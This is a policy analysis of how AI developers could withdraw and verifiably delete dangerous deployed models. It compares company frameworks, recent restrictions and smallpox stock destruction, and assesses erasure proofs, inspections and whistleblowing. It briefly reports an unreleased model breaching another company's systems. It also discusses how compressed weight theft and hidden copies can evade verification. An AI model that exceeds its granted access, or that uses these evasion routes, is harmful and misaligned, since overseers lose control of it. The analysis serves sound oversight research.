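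In April 2025, OpenAI changed its rule for releasing models, Fortune (2025) reported. It had promised not to release a model that presented more than a "medium" risk, but now it would consider releasing a "high risk" model once it had taken steps to reduce the dangers. The rule is part of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which concentrates on safeguards for future models more capable than those the company already had. AI Lab Watch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, judged that the document "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI had not specified how sure it must be that its safeguards work. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written with Californian and European law in mind, applies the company's risk procedures to models that the public already uses and, in some cases, to internal ones.

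The table compares the main frameworks. Companies revise them often, so the dates matter.

| Developer and version | Response when the risk is too high | Models already in use? | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Interim measures, then withdrawal; deletion if security falls short | Yes | For testing only |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Public account of risks and benefits; delays in some competitive situations | Yes, in its reports | For reports only |
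| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safeguards before release; a halt to development at the highest level until it has defined adequate ones | Mainly a check before release | None for withdrawal |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Release only after an internal body accepts the safety case | Yes, it can update safeguards | None for withdrawal |
| Meta, February 2025 | No release, or a stop to development | Mainly a check before release | None for withdrawal |
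| xAI, August 2025 | Temporary shutdown if continued running would make a catastrophe materially more likely | Yes | None for withdrawal |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Pause in development and deployment until safeguards catch up | Possibly, under "deployment" | None for withdrawal |

Anthropic's abandoned section 6.2 was the most explicit about a running system, and xAI's provision is the next most explicit. However, xAI's provision is an emergency stop, and the company can restart the model once it has found a narrower remedy. These frameworks usually make release depend on safeguards, which leaves a gap when someone discovers the danger after release, as the testers do in the invented case.

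### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, whose administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that each company is supposed to monitor its models' capabilities and behavior, including in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. An internal team is then supposed to check those controls, an outside auditor to assess them, and an independent board committee to make sure the company fixes any problems. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive attended the White House meeting but did not sign.

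The accord's monitoring applies during deployment as well as training, but the accord has no rule for withdrawing a model. Each company would decide for itself whether a problem could be fixed only by taking the model off sale. Trump called the accord "morally binding". NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that the accord has no penalties and leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will apply.

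Two months later, on 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for their controls, and they will "aim" to have the board committees meet. Members of the nuclear ban treaty also set their time limit after accepting the duty, but that limit was for destroying weapons. The AI companies have accepted dates only for setting up oversight. The auditors may eventually matter more than the dates, since they could confirm that a model had stopped running.

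### What developers have withdrawn in practice

Anthropic has sometimes given more than its guaranteed sixty days' notice for routine retirements. Users had about six months' notice before it retired Claude 3 Opus in January 2026, and about two and a half months' notice for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2025. That was enough for an orderly change, but users could move to newer and generally better models, whereas section 6.2 would have required a weaker replacement.

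A model can remain in use after its developer retires it. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Opus on the date it had announced but later made the model available again to paying subscribers. It has also promised to preserve the weights of its public models. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on schedule in February 2026, but software developers could still reach versions of it through the company's API. Continued access helps users who miss a model, but it would defeat the purpose of a retirement deadline for a model that helps with biological weapons.

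Developers can also act within days. In April 2025 OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o after an update had made the model excessively flattering. In January 2026, after users had made sexualised pictures of real people without their consent using xAI's Grok model, xAI limited Grok's image generation on the social network X to paying subscribers. Within about a week it also blocked edits that undressed real people. By then regulators in several countries were pressing the company. Neither developer had to give up much income, because OpenAI had an earlier version to fall back on and xAI could keep selling the rest of its product.

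Some observers worry less about models that developers keep on their own servers, because developers can act quickly. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the stakes of biological and cyber misuse are relatively low for such models because small misuse will probably come first and the company can then "undeploy" the model. Relying on undeployment is reasonable for many kinds of fraud or hacking, but it is a poor defence against a biological weapon, because the first attack anyone notices could be catastrophic.

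Restricting a model can also take a lot of work. According to Karnofsky, Anthropic had to build filters into its live systems to block dangerous biology and chemistry, and keep those filters cheap and fast. It also had to deal with customers whose harmless questions were blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure that partners serving its models on other platforms ran the same filters. With a full withdrawal, nobody would have to separate harmless questions from dangerous ones, but every partner would still have to cooperate. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised to rehearse for emergencies, including ones in which it would have to restrict access to a model.

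Withholding a model from general release is easier for a developer than withdrawing it later. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, generally available. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to selected organisations that maintain or defend important software. It later announced that it would extend access to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. The decision is good evidence that a leading developer will give up some sales of its most capable model for the sake of safety. But Anthropic did not have to take the model away from anyone, and it continued to sell other models. The expansion also shows how a restriction can loosen without a formal decision to end it.

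OpenAI imposed the most substantial restrictions of 2026 after one of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Around the same time, OpenAI found early signs that another unreleased model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its framework. It described both events in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026. The company paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It also stopped much of its research on Astra and cybersecurity until the work could meet a tougher security standard, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the new monitoring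 added about 20 percent to OpenAI's computing needs.

The pause was a real setback to OpenAI's research and training, and no law required it, but customers did not lose a product. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, told reporters the work would stay paused for as long as it took to meet the new requirements. Such a condition is sensible for a model that the company hopes to make safe, because a fixed date could end the pause too early. But when a dangerous model is already on sale, an open-ended condition lets the company keep earning from it while it works on the problem.

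On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, this meant that the model, with the right tools and access, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. The company strengthened its safeguards in response and has since released the model. It was also rewriting the framework that defined the Critical level. The changes it announced mostly tightened the rules, with more monitoring and earlier security checks. Still, OpenAI decided what the threshold meant, whether Astra had crossed it and which safeguards were enough while it was preparing to sell the model.

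## How does removing model weights differ from destroying a stockpile?

Workers in Kentucky destroyed the last declared American chemical munition, a rocket, in 2023, leaving one fewer in the world. A developer that deletes a file of model weights, however, destroys one copy of something that may exist in hundreds of places, and anyone who still has a copy has the whole model. Weights are therefore much harder to count and find than a stockpile. The main reason to delete them is that they are, for a while, expensive to make again.

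### Counting, copying and finding

Inspectors can count warheads and weigh nerve agent, and the totals stay accurate from one day to the next. The number of copies of a popular model can change through the day, as the developer loads the weights onto extra machines for busy hours and later uses those machines for other work. Even an exact count wouldn't help much, because a developer that deletes 99 of its 100 copies has removed almost none of the danger. It can copy the last one back onto the other 99 machines the same day. Percentage targets like those in the Chemical Weapons Convention make sense for nerve agent, since a state that destroys 99 percent of its stockpile has removed most of the danger, but they wouldn't be meaningful for weights.

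Copying weights also costs almost nothing, whereas every new warhead needs its own uranium or plutonium. A terabyte of weights (8 trillion bits) takes about 13 minutes to transfer over a link that carries 10 gigabits per second, which is ordinary equipment in a data centre. A home connection that uploads at 100 megabits per second would take about 22 hours.

Uranium and plutonium emit radiation that a nearby detector can pick up, and nerve agents leave residues in soil and on equipment, but a drive holding a dangerous model looks the same as a drive holding any other data. Running the model takes electricity and specialised chips, but so does running a harmless one, and an observer outside the building could not tell which was running.

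A thief who steals a warhead still needs a way to deliver it and may need codes to arm it, while one who steals model weights needs chips to run them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of sixteen H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, at about $500,000. Each has 80 gigabytes of memory, so sixteen can hold about 1.3 terabytes, enough for the top openly published models. Few individuals could pay that, but a criminal group or a small state could, and renting the chips would cost much less. The proposed agreement would allow groups of up to sixteen H100s outside monitored buildings, so even that strict regime might not stop someone from running a stolen model.

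### Where the copies are

A promise to delete a model has to cover much more than the file that answers customers' questions.

| Copy | Where it is | Why a deletion could miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Training checkpoints | The developer's storage and the machines used for training | Staff may think of them as old working files |
| Serving copies | Data centres in several places | Switching a machine off clears its memory but not its disks |
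| Backups | Separate storage, often at another site | They exist to survive a deletion |
| Cloud partners' copies | Companies that offer the model on their own platforms | The partner may have to do the deleting |
| Compressed versions | Machines that serve the model more cheaply | The file is smaller and doesn't match the original |
| Fine-tuned versions, which have had extra training for a particular job | Research teams, product teams and customers' accounts | The extra training has changed the numbers slightly |
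| Stolen copies | Unknown | The developer may not know they exist |

Some fine-tuned versions of a model are more dangerous than the product. To find out what a determined criminal could get from a model, developers test versions that don't refuse harmful requests. Failing to delete one of those versions would be worse than failing to delete the original.

Barnett points out that a developer could also try to cheat by extracting the weights from its own secure hardware, and that this would be much easier for the developer than for an outside thief. Whether inspectors could rule this out is a separate question.

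### Compression and theft

The 13-minute figure applies to someone who is free to use the link. An intruder usually has to send the weights out slowly, hidden in ordinary traffic, to avoid being noticed. Compressing the weights first would shorten the theft. Companies already compress models by a factor of two or four to run them cheaply, but they need the compressed version to work immediately. A thief can compress the weights further by accepting a version that needs repair afterwards. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) models such a theft and estimates that 16-fold to 100-fold compression is possible this way with little loss of ability, which would cut the time needed from months to days.

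In the paper's model, the chance of detection is the same every day, so a shorter theft is much more likely to succeed. If stealing the weights takes 180 days and the developer has a 1 percent chance of noticing each day, the intruder gets all of them about one time in six. With 16-fold compression, the theft takes eleven days and succeeds almost nine times in ten. If a developer kept a dangerous model running for a ninety-day transition, an intruder would have time to steal the compressed weights but not the uncompressed ones.

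The evidence is thinner for the largest models. The 16-fold result came from a model with 1.5 billion weights, tiny by current standards, which lost 1.6 percent on a test of general knowledge. Brown and colleagues also found signs that bigger models compress more easily, but the most extreme figures are based on how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals, not on how well a leading model performed after a theft.

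Forensic watermarking is a cheap defence in which the developer hides identifying marks in the weights. If a stolen copy turns up, the marks help investigators work out where it came from, but they don't help anyone find a copy that stays hidden.

### Models that learned from the original

A model distilled from the original's answers is not a copy and need not contain any of the original's weights, so a search for copies would not find it and a promise to delete "every copy" would not cover it.

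How much of the danger survives distillation is uncertain. According to Brown and colleagues, models distilled from outputs alone usually perform significantly worse than the original. But *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay by the research group Epoch AI, reports that DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97 percent of the original's capabilities using 3 percent of the training computation. DistilBERT was a small model with modest abilities, so it is weak evidence about expert help with biology. An imitator also has to obtain the dangerous answers to learn from them. A filter that blocks advanced biology during the transition therefore does some good even after the model is gone, because it keeps those answers out of other people's training data.

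The developer probably has distilled models of its own, since distillation is a common way to make smaller, cheaper products. It can withdraw those if it names them in its promise.

### Once the weights are public

A developer that publishes a model's weights may not know who downloaded them, and the people who did can run the model on their own machines without contacting the developer. Taking down the web page only stops new downloads from that page. Changing the licence may make some uses unlawful, but the model works just as well for someone who ignores the licence.

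Weights shared with only a limited group can also spread beyond the developer's control. In early 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them on a file-sharing network. Meta sent takedown notices, but people kept sharing copies. Barnett thinks authorities might be able to step in if only a small group has the weights, but would find it extremely difficult to verify that nobody had made further copies.

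Barnett rates even the training of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse, whether or not anyone publishes it. On that view, governments should prevent the training, and a later promise to delete the model is a poor substitute. This is right if the aim is to convince a rival government that no copy exists anywhere. But a transition commitment can aim only to reduce the number of people able to misuse the model. Going from millions of users to a few possible holders of hidden copies achieves that, even if nobody can prove that no copies remain.

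### What it costs to make the model again

Suppose the developer in the invented case spent $1 billion on the computing that trained its model. After a complete deletion, anyone who wants the same abilities has to train a new model, but this takes less computing each year because training methods and data improve. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. At the low end, the $1 billion run would cost about $333 million after one year, $111 million after two and $37 million after three.

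| Yearly fall in computing needed | Cost after one year | Cost after three years | Time until the cost reaches $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | $500 million | $125 million | 10 years |
| 3 times | $333 million | $37 million | 6.3 years |
| 10 times | $100 million | $1 million | 3 years |
| 60 times | $17 million | $4,600 | 1.7 years |

These sums hold the price of computing constant and leave out salaries, data and failed experiments. The $4,600 figure is only illustrative, because it extrapolates a very high estimate far beyond the period it came from.

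That estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, and several of its staff wrote the proposed agreement on chips. The analysis used models from 2023 to 2025 to measure how quickly the minimum training computation needed to reach each level of ability had fallen. The weighted average was 60 times a year and the median was 16. The forecast for the following year was about 20 times, with an 80 percent range from 2 to 200. In the discussion under the full post, which has the same title, one objection was that some of the trend lines start from unusually inefficient models, which makes later ones look better. The reply was that ability levels without those models still showed falls of 16 to 26 times.

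The figure of 3 comes from older data, for 2012 to 2023, and covers only pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. *The Price of Progress* (2025) supports it indirectly. It found that the price of running a model at a given level of benchmark performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, but only about 3 after adjusting for competition and cheaper hardware. Training costs may have changed at a different rate. Epoch AI's best guess for training is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80 percent range from 2 to 50, but it warns that the estimates rely on little data because companies often don't disclose how much computing they used. About 10 seems a reasonable middle value, but nobody knows the rate precisely enough for a commitment to depend on whether it is 3 or 10.

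The rate may also be rising. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* described AI as contributing increasingly to its own development. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI's pretraining progress sped up steeply in 2026 and could surge again as soon as 2027. But the company attributed the 2026 change mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and progress from buying more chips doesn't make an old model cheaper to reproduce. Similar caution applies to the evaluation group METR's finding, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that Anthropic's capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half.

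All these estimates measure general ability, mostly by benchmark scores. A new model with the same scores might be better or worse at biology. It might be worse, for example, if its developer left the relevant material out of the training data.

### The smallpox stocks

The closest physical parallel is the smallpox virus. A small sample can be grown into a large one, so a laboratory that destroys 99 of its 100 vials has achieved as little as a developer that deletes all but one copy of a model's weights. Even if every vial were destroyed, the information needed to rebuild the virus might survive.

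After the World Health Organization (WHO) declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, the known stocks went to two high-security laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia. WHO first planned to destroy them in 1993, according to The Scientist's *WHO punts on smallpox*. Its member governments later chose 30 June 1999, according to *Smallpox Still Haunts Scientists*. They then let the laboratories keep the virus until 2002 at the latest, and later extended that permission, according to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2003). In 2011 they reaffirmed that the stocks should be destroyed but set no date. In 2024 they endorsed keeping the virus, with another review planned for 2029 or sooner, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*.

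Each delay in destroying the smallpox virus had a respectable reason, usually that scientists needed live virus to develop tests, vaccines and drugs, but new reasons appeared as old ones expired. American regulators approved the first smallpox drug in July 2018. Two months later, according to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019), most of WHO's advisers thought scientists still needed the virus for antiviral research, and the committee stressed the value of a second drug that worked differently. Nobody was making large profits from the virus, so a developer earning $5 million a day from a model would have a stronger motive to find one more use for it.

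The inventory was also incomplete. In 2014, staff at an American government facility found sixteen decades-old vials that nobody had sent to the official repository. Six held live virus. After testing, the vials' contents were destroyed in front of WHO staff and other witnesses. Nothing suggests that anyone had hidden them. A developer with thousands of drives and years of backups could likewise make an honest but incorrect declaration.

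Even a perfect inventory of smallpox stocks would not rule out the virus's return, because researchers have published the genomes of about fifty strains. Albarnaz, Torres and Smith (2018), in *Modulating Vaccinia Virus Immunomodulators to Improve Immunological Memory*, had little doubt that someone could recreate the virus, though nobody had done it and it would take a sustained and deliberate effort. WHO forbids any attempt and bars every laboratory except the two official ones from holding more than a fifth of the genome. Skill also remains a barrier. *Horsepox and the need for a new norm* quotes Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist who advises WHO, as saying that a published experiment with a related virus included things "I wouldn't know how to do".

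The public genome has made destruction less useful, but some scientists still favour it. *Remaining Questions about Clinical Variola Major* argues that if the official stocks were gone, any new case would have to result from a deliberate act. The forgotten vials weaken that argument, since one of them could also start an outbreak. The argument is weaker still for AI, because a case of smallpox is hard to miss, whereas someone could run a supposedly deleted model on private machines for years without outsiders noticing.

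### What survives when weapons are destroyed

The contrast so far is slightly overstated, because destroying a stockpile doesn't remove the ability to make weapons either. South Africa destroyed its bomb designs, but its engineers still knew how to build a bomb. Chemists still know how to make nerve agents, and in 1995 the Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo killed more than a dozen people in Tokyo with sarin it had made without a state's help. The United States has also kept the cores of many warheads it took apart.

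Nuclear disarmament lasts mainly because bomb material is hard to get. A state that knows how to build a bomb still needs weapons-grade uranium or plutonium, which takes large plants to produce and can be tracked by inspectors. Chips play a similar role in AI. Scher and colleagues argue that governments could check limits on training because leading models need thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and Barnett adds that a handful of factories make nearly all the best ones. A small group that learns exactly how a deleted model was trained still can't train it at home, so in this respect removing weights is more like destroying warheads than the ease of copying weights suggests.

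A developer that deletes a model normally keeps the chips, training data, code and staff, and goes on using them for other models. This is like dismantling a warhead but keeping the core, the factory and the engineers. The need for chips also becomes a weaker barrier to rebuilding the model every year, because better training methods require fewer of them, while a bomb needs roughly as much uranium as it did decades ago. Governments could strengthen the barrier by monitoring how large groups of chips are used, but that is a much bigger undertaking than one company's promise.

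### How long a deletion lasts

Deletion is most effective against future theft. Once the last copy is gone, nobody can steal the model from the developer. This protection is immediate and permanent, but it doesn't undo a theft that has already happened.

Deletion protects less against the developer itself, which could start retraining the next day and might finish within months. The cost would deter retraining at first, since $1 billion is 200 days of revenue at $5 million a day. After falling for three years at the slowest rate in Barnett's range, the cost would be $37 million, or about one week's revenue. By then a promise not to rebuild the model would matter more than the deletion.

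If one leading developer deletes its model and no other developer is bound, rivals could be selling the same abilities within about six months. Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States alone stopped AI development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and American companies are often only a few months apart. Smaller groups would take longer because they would have to wait for the cost to fall. It would reach about $1 million after three years if it fell tenfold each year, or after more than six years if it fell threefold.

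These periods start when the model is first trained, not when the developer deletes it. At the slowest rate, reproducing the model at the time of deletion would cost an imitator $1 billion if the developer deletes it immediately, but about $110 million if the developer waits two years.

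## Can anyone prove that every copy has been deleted?

With enough access, an inspector can show that a particular drive no longer holds a model's weights. Showing that a whole company no longer holds them is much harder, and nobody can prove that no copy exists anywhere. A promise to "delete the model" could cover one drive, the whole company or every copy in existence, so a transition commitment has to specify what the developer must prove.

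To confirm that a drive holds no copy of the model, an inspector has to test or destroy the drive. To confirm that a company has no copies, the inspector also needs a list of its drives, cloud accounts and backups, and some reason to believe the list is complete. To confirm that no copies exist anywhere, the inspector would have to rule out every past theft and leak, which no examination of the developer's machines can do.

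Suppose the developer in the invented case has a site with 100 petabytes of storage, enough for 100,000 copies of a one-terabyte model. If the developer erases 99.999 percent of that storage, the remaining terabyte can still hold the whole model, or sixteen copies if someone has compressed the weights 16-fold.

### Filling the storage with random data

*Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010) describes a way to check that a small device has erased its memory. The inspector's computer sends the device enough random data to fill its writable memory, and the device sends the data back. Random data can't be compressed, so the device must have overwritten everything in that memory to return it all.

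Sending all the data back is slow, so the device can return a short checksum instead. An ordinary checksum would be insecure, because the device could calculate it as the data arrived, without storing the data. Perito and Tsudik use a checksum that requires a key, and the key is the last part of the random data. The device can't start calculating until it has the key, so it has to store the rest of the data first.

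The method works only if the inspector knows how much memory the device has, nobody has altered the hardware, and the device gets no outside help. Perito and Tsudik tested it on a wireless sensor with 644 kilobytes of memory. The sensor took about a minute to receive the data and another 28 to 95 seconds to calculate the checksum. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) compared seven such methods on three small devices and found that none was best in every setting. The largest device had 440 kilobytes of memory, and a one-terabyte model is more than two million times that size.

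Filling 100 petabytes of storage over a single 10-gigabit link would take about two and a half years. A thousand links working at once would finish in under a day, but the site could do nothing else in the meantime. Checking the result is much quicker because the inspector can request a random sample of blocks. If a fraction *f* of the blocks is wrong and the inspector checks *t* of them, the chance of finding at least one wrong block is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*t*. One hidden copy takes up a hundred-thousandth of the site's storage, so 300,000 checks would find it about 95 percent of the time. With 4-kilobyte blocks, the inspector would read only 1.2 gigabytes. For the same chance of finding a copy compressed 16-fold, the inspector would need 4.8 million checks, which is still only about 19 gigabytes.

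Outside help is therefore a bigger obstacle than the size of the site. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) points out that a device can trivially cheat if another machine works out the reply for it. The paper's methods allow for a helper as long as its connection to the device is fairly slow, because the inspector times the answers. But connections between machines in a data centre are very fast, so inspectors would have to isolate each machine or fill the whole site at once. These methods also prove less. In an example from Gil-Pons and colleagues, one of them guarantees the erasure of 90 percent of an 8-kilobyte memory. If the same percentage were guaranteed at the 100-petabyte site, the remaining 10 percent would have room for 10,000 copies.

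The inspector may also be wrong about how much storage there is. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), a July 2025 draft of guidance from the US standards agency NIST, gives the example of a drive with 1,024 gigabytes of physical space, of which the user can reach only 900. The drive keeps the rest in reserve to last longer and run faster, and old data can remain there. A site with 100 petabytes of usable space on such drives would have almost 14 petabytes in reserve. A developer would probably have to alter the drives' internal software to hide a model there, but the method depends on nobody having done so.

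### Destroying the key

A developer can avoid overwriting all that storage if it has only ever stored the weights in encrypted form. Destroying the key makes every encrypted copy unreadable at once, including forgotten backups. According to Chandramouli and Hibbard, this method, called cryptographic erasure, typically takes a fraction of a second and may be the only workable one for cloud storage, where the customer can't get at the physical drives. That would suit a developer that rents data centres in several countries.

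Cryptographic erasure fails if the developer first stored the weights unencrypted and turned encryption on later, because the earlier data may still be on the drive. The developer would therefore have to encrypt every checkpoint from the first day of training, long before anyone knew whether the model would be dangerous. A developer could easily do this for all its models.

It also fails if anyone has kept a copy of the key. A typical strong key is 256 bits (32 bytes) long, short enough to write on a slip of paper, so no search of a company could rule out a copy. But a developer can guard one key much more carefully than thousands of copies of a model. It could generate the key inside a tamper-resistant device that never releases it, and let an outside auditor confirm this. Even then, the developer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so someone could save an unencrypted copy on any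 machine that answers customers' questions.

For drives that have held unencrypted weights, the draft describes three levels of erasure. "Clearing" a drive overwrites it with ordinary commands, which prevents simple recovery. "Purging" makes recovery infeasible even for an advanced laboratory, but may leave the drive usable. "Destroying" makes both the data and the drive unusable, for example by melting it. A developer retiring a dangerous model would want at least the "purge" level, and some familiar methods don't reach it. Overwriting can miss the reserve space on flash drives, and strong magnets don't erase flash memory. The draft also advises against shredding drives unless they hold only the least sensitive data, because each fragment of a modern drive can contain so much.

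NIST published the final version, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025), that September. It refers readers to outside standards for most techniques but gives fuller advice on cryptographic erasure, including when an organisation may rely on keys managed outside the drive.

The draft also recommends a certificate for each drive, with its serial number, the method and tool used, and the names of the people who checked the result. These certificates are good evidence about the drives they list. But Chandramouli and Hibbard warn that if the company lost track of some drives earlier, its certificates can't show whether it erased everything it should have.

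### Keeping track of copies from the start

Secure hardware could prevent stray copies. Some AI chips have a trusted execution environment, a protected mode that runs only approved code and hides the data from whoever operates the machine. If readable weights existed only inside such chips, the developer's own staff couldn't copy them, and destroying the decryption keys would be much stronger evidence of deletion.

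This assumes that the hardware can resist tampering by its owner, who has years of physical access to it. Scher and Thiergart (2024) note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that Nvidia's H100 chip already has a protected mode, but they think it is unclear whether that mode can resist a determined attacker and that new chips might be needed. An attacker might also use a side-channel attack, which reconstructs the weights from physical traces such as a chip's power use. Secure hardware can't help with a model the developer has already trained on ordinary machines.

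A tamper-evident log is easier to build. The developer's software records each time someone creates, moves or deletes a copy, and each entry includes a short digital fingerprint of the entry before it. If anyone changes an old entry, the fingerprints no longer match, which exposes the edit. But the log can't reveal a copy that nobody recorded.

Fingerprinting the traffic itself would reduce that problem. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would sit on a data centre's connections and take a timestamped fingerprint of everything that goes in or out. Inspectors could later ask the developer to show that its declared work accounts for the traffic, so it would have to explain a terabyte of weights leaving the building. The design doesn't cover undeclared computers, and it would miss a drive that an employee carried out.

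### Inspectors and staff

Inspectors don't need new technology to watch the developer destroy drives, match serial numbers to certificates, or compare purchase records with the drives on site. If a company bought 12,000 drives and can account for only 11,990, it has to explain the missing ten. Production records helped inspectors in a similar way after South Africa dismantled its nuclear bombs. But purchase records don't cover a drive that an employee bought in a shop, and inspectors are unlikely to find one during a site visit.

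People who work at the company may know about such a drive. Scher and Thiergart propose interviews in neutral places, reporting channels that can withstand surveillance, and asylum for people who report a government. For a private company, legal protection and a confidential line to the regulator would serve much the same purpose. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, regard whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to use, but say their effectiveness depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are.

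A hidden copy is more likely to be reported if more people know about it. Suppose each person who knows has a 10 percent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is 88 percent if twenty people know, but only 19 percent if two know. Running a secret service for customers would probably take dozens of people, while keeping a drive in a safe takes one or two. Relying on staff to report violations is therefore a much better way to check that a company has stopped using a model than to check that it has deleted every copy.

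### Why Barnett considers deletion unsolved

Barnett argues that even a developer that had deleted every copy might be unable to convince other countries. Complete logs of the training run would not prove deletion, because the developer could have taken the weights out through a side channel. Surveillance that began after training would not prove it either, because someone might already have removed a copy. Barnett concludes that once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, governments should at least monitor the developer's inference and watch for leaks, and that even this may not be enough.

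The methods above can't answer this argument, because each gives evidence about declared machines or recorded events, and a hidden copy could be on an undeclared machine with no record of its creation. An inspector couldn't distinguish a company that has deleted every copy from one that has kept a copy on a drive in a safe.

But Barnett is mainly concerned with rival governments that need high assurance, and accepts that comprehensive monitoring may not suit arrangements based on legal liability or company reporting. A company that hides a copy can't openly sell access to it and has to trust everyone who knows about it, any of whom could later use that knowledge against the company. These drawbacks make cheating less attractive, though they don't prove deletion.

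### Checking use instead of possession

Running a model takes specialised chips, so inspectors could instead try to confirm that nobody is running the retired one. They could monitor inference for forbidden work, such as designing biological weapons, or check that chips run only approved models.

Inspectors could check which model is running by re-running a sample of the work. The developer would record the questions its chips processed, the answers they produced and the model it says it used. Inspectors would pick some questions at random, put them to the declared model on a computer that both sides trust, and compare the new answers with the recorded ones. If the developer had secretly used the retired model, many of the answers would differ. Technicians would need to control the small random variations that occur when a model runs twice, and keep the developer's information confidential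 on the trusted computer.

Re-running checks only the work that the developer declares. To look for undeclared work, inspectors could compare the computing that the declared work needed with the amount the site's chips could have done. This is more useful for detecting training than inference. If a site has 100,000 chips and inspectors can account for 99 percent of their time, the remaining 1 percent is equivalent to 1,000 chips. That is far too few to train a leading model quickly, but enough to run 62 copies of the retired model if each copy needs sixteen chips.

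Some other tools for policing training would not help either. Scher and Thiergart favour limiting the data that can pass between small groups of chips, because large training runs need connections between groups and ordinary inference doesn't. A developer could easily run a retired model under such a limit.

They think the most promising way to monitor all use of a model is to keep its weights in a few closely watched data centres, secure enough that even the developer's own staff can't remove them. The developer in the invented case could start this during its ninety days by withdrawing the model from rented sites abroad and serving it from one or two places. That would make the final deletion easier to check, but it wouldn't reveal copies made before the move.

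Restricting chips to approved models would be more thorough. A list of forbidden models would be easy to evade, because a little extra training changes the weights so that the file no longer matches. A list of approved models avoids this problem, but it works only if the restriction covers nearly every chip that could run the retired model. Scher and Thiergart think this would be very difficult even for a model that needs more than 64 leading chips, and probably infeasible for one that runs on consumer hardware. Barnett warns that governments would have to find and monitor even small groups of chips, which may be too hard.

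### How ready the methods are

Scher and Thiergart estimated how long governments would need to design and introduce many of these methods. They rated feasibility "high" if they knew of no major technical obstacle, and "medium" if fewer than 200 experts could probably solve the remaining problems in a year.

| Method | Feasibility | Time needed | How a hidden copy could escape it |
|---|---|---|---|
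| Whistleblower programmes | High | Under 1 year | Very few people know about it |
| Staff interviews | High | Under 1 year | Those who know lie successfully |
| Recognising work from power use and similar signals | High | Under 2 years | Nobody is running it, or it runs elsewhere |
| Tamper-evident audit trail | Medium | 1–3 years | Nobody recorded it |
| Trusted execution environments | Medium | 1–4 years | Someone breaks the hardware |
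| Keeping weights in one data centre | Medium | 1–5 years | It left before monitoring began |
| Chips that run only approved models | Medium | 2–6 years | It runs on chips outside the scheme |

Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of these figures and call their assumptions very optimistic. They assume political will like that in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which no company's voluntary promise is likely to produce. But they assume the cheater is a powerful government. Some of the methods might work sooner against a company whose own government wants to catch it.

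Baker and colleagues reach a similar view of which methods are ready. They propose six sources of evidence: security features in chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews, and national intelligence. They think each could eventually verify compliance alone, but that cheats could probably get around the technical ones until research makes substantial progress. They think whistleblowers and interviews could give some assurance with little preparation. However, their study covers only activities that use thousands of leading chips for months. A public service earning $5 million a day might well be that large, but a company's private use of a retired model on sixteen chips would be far too small.

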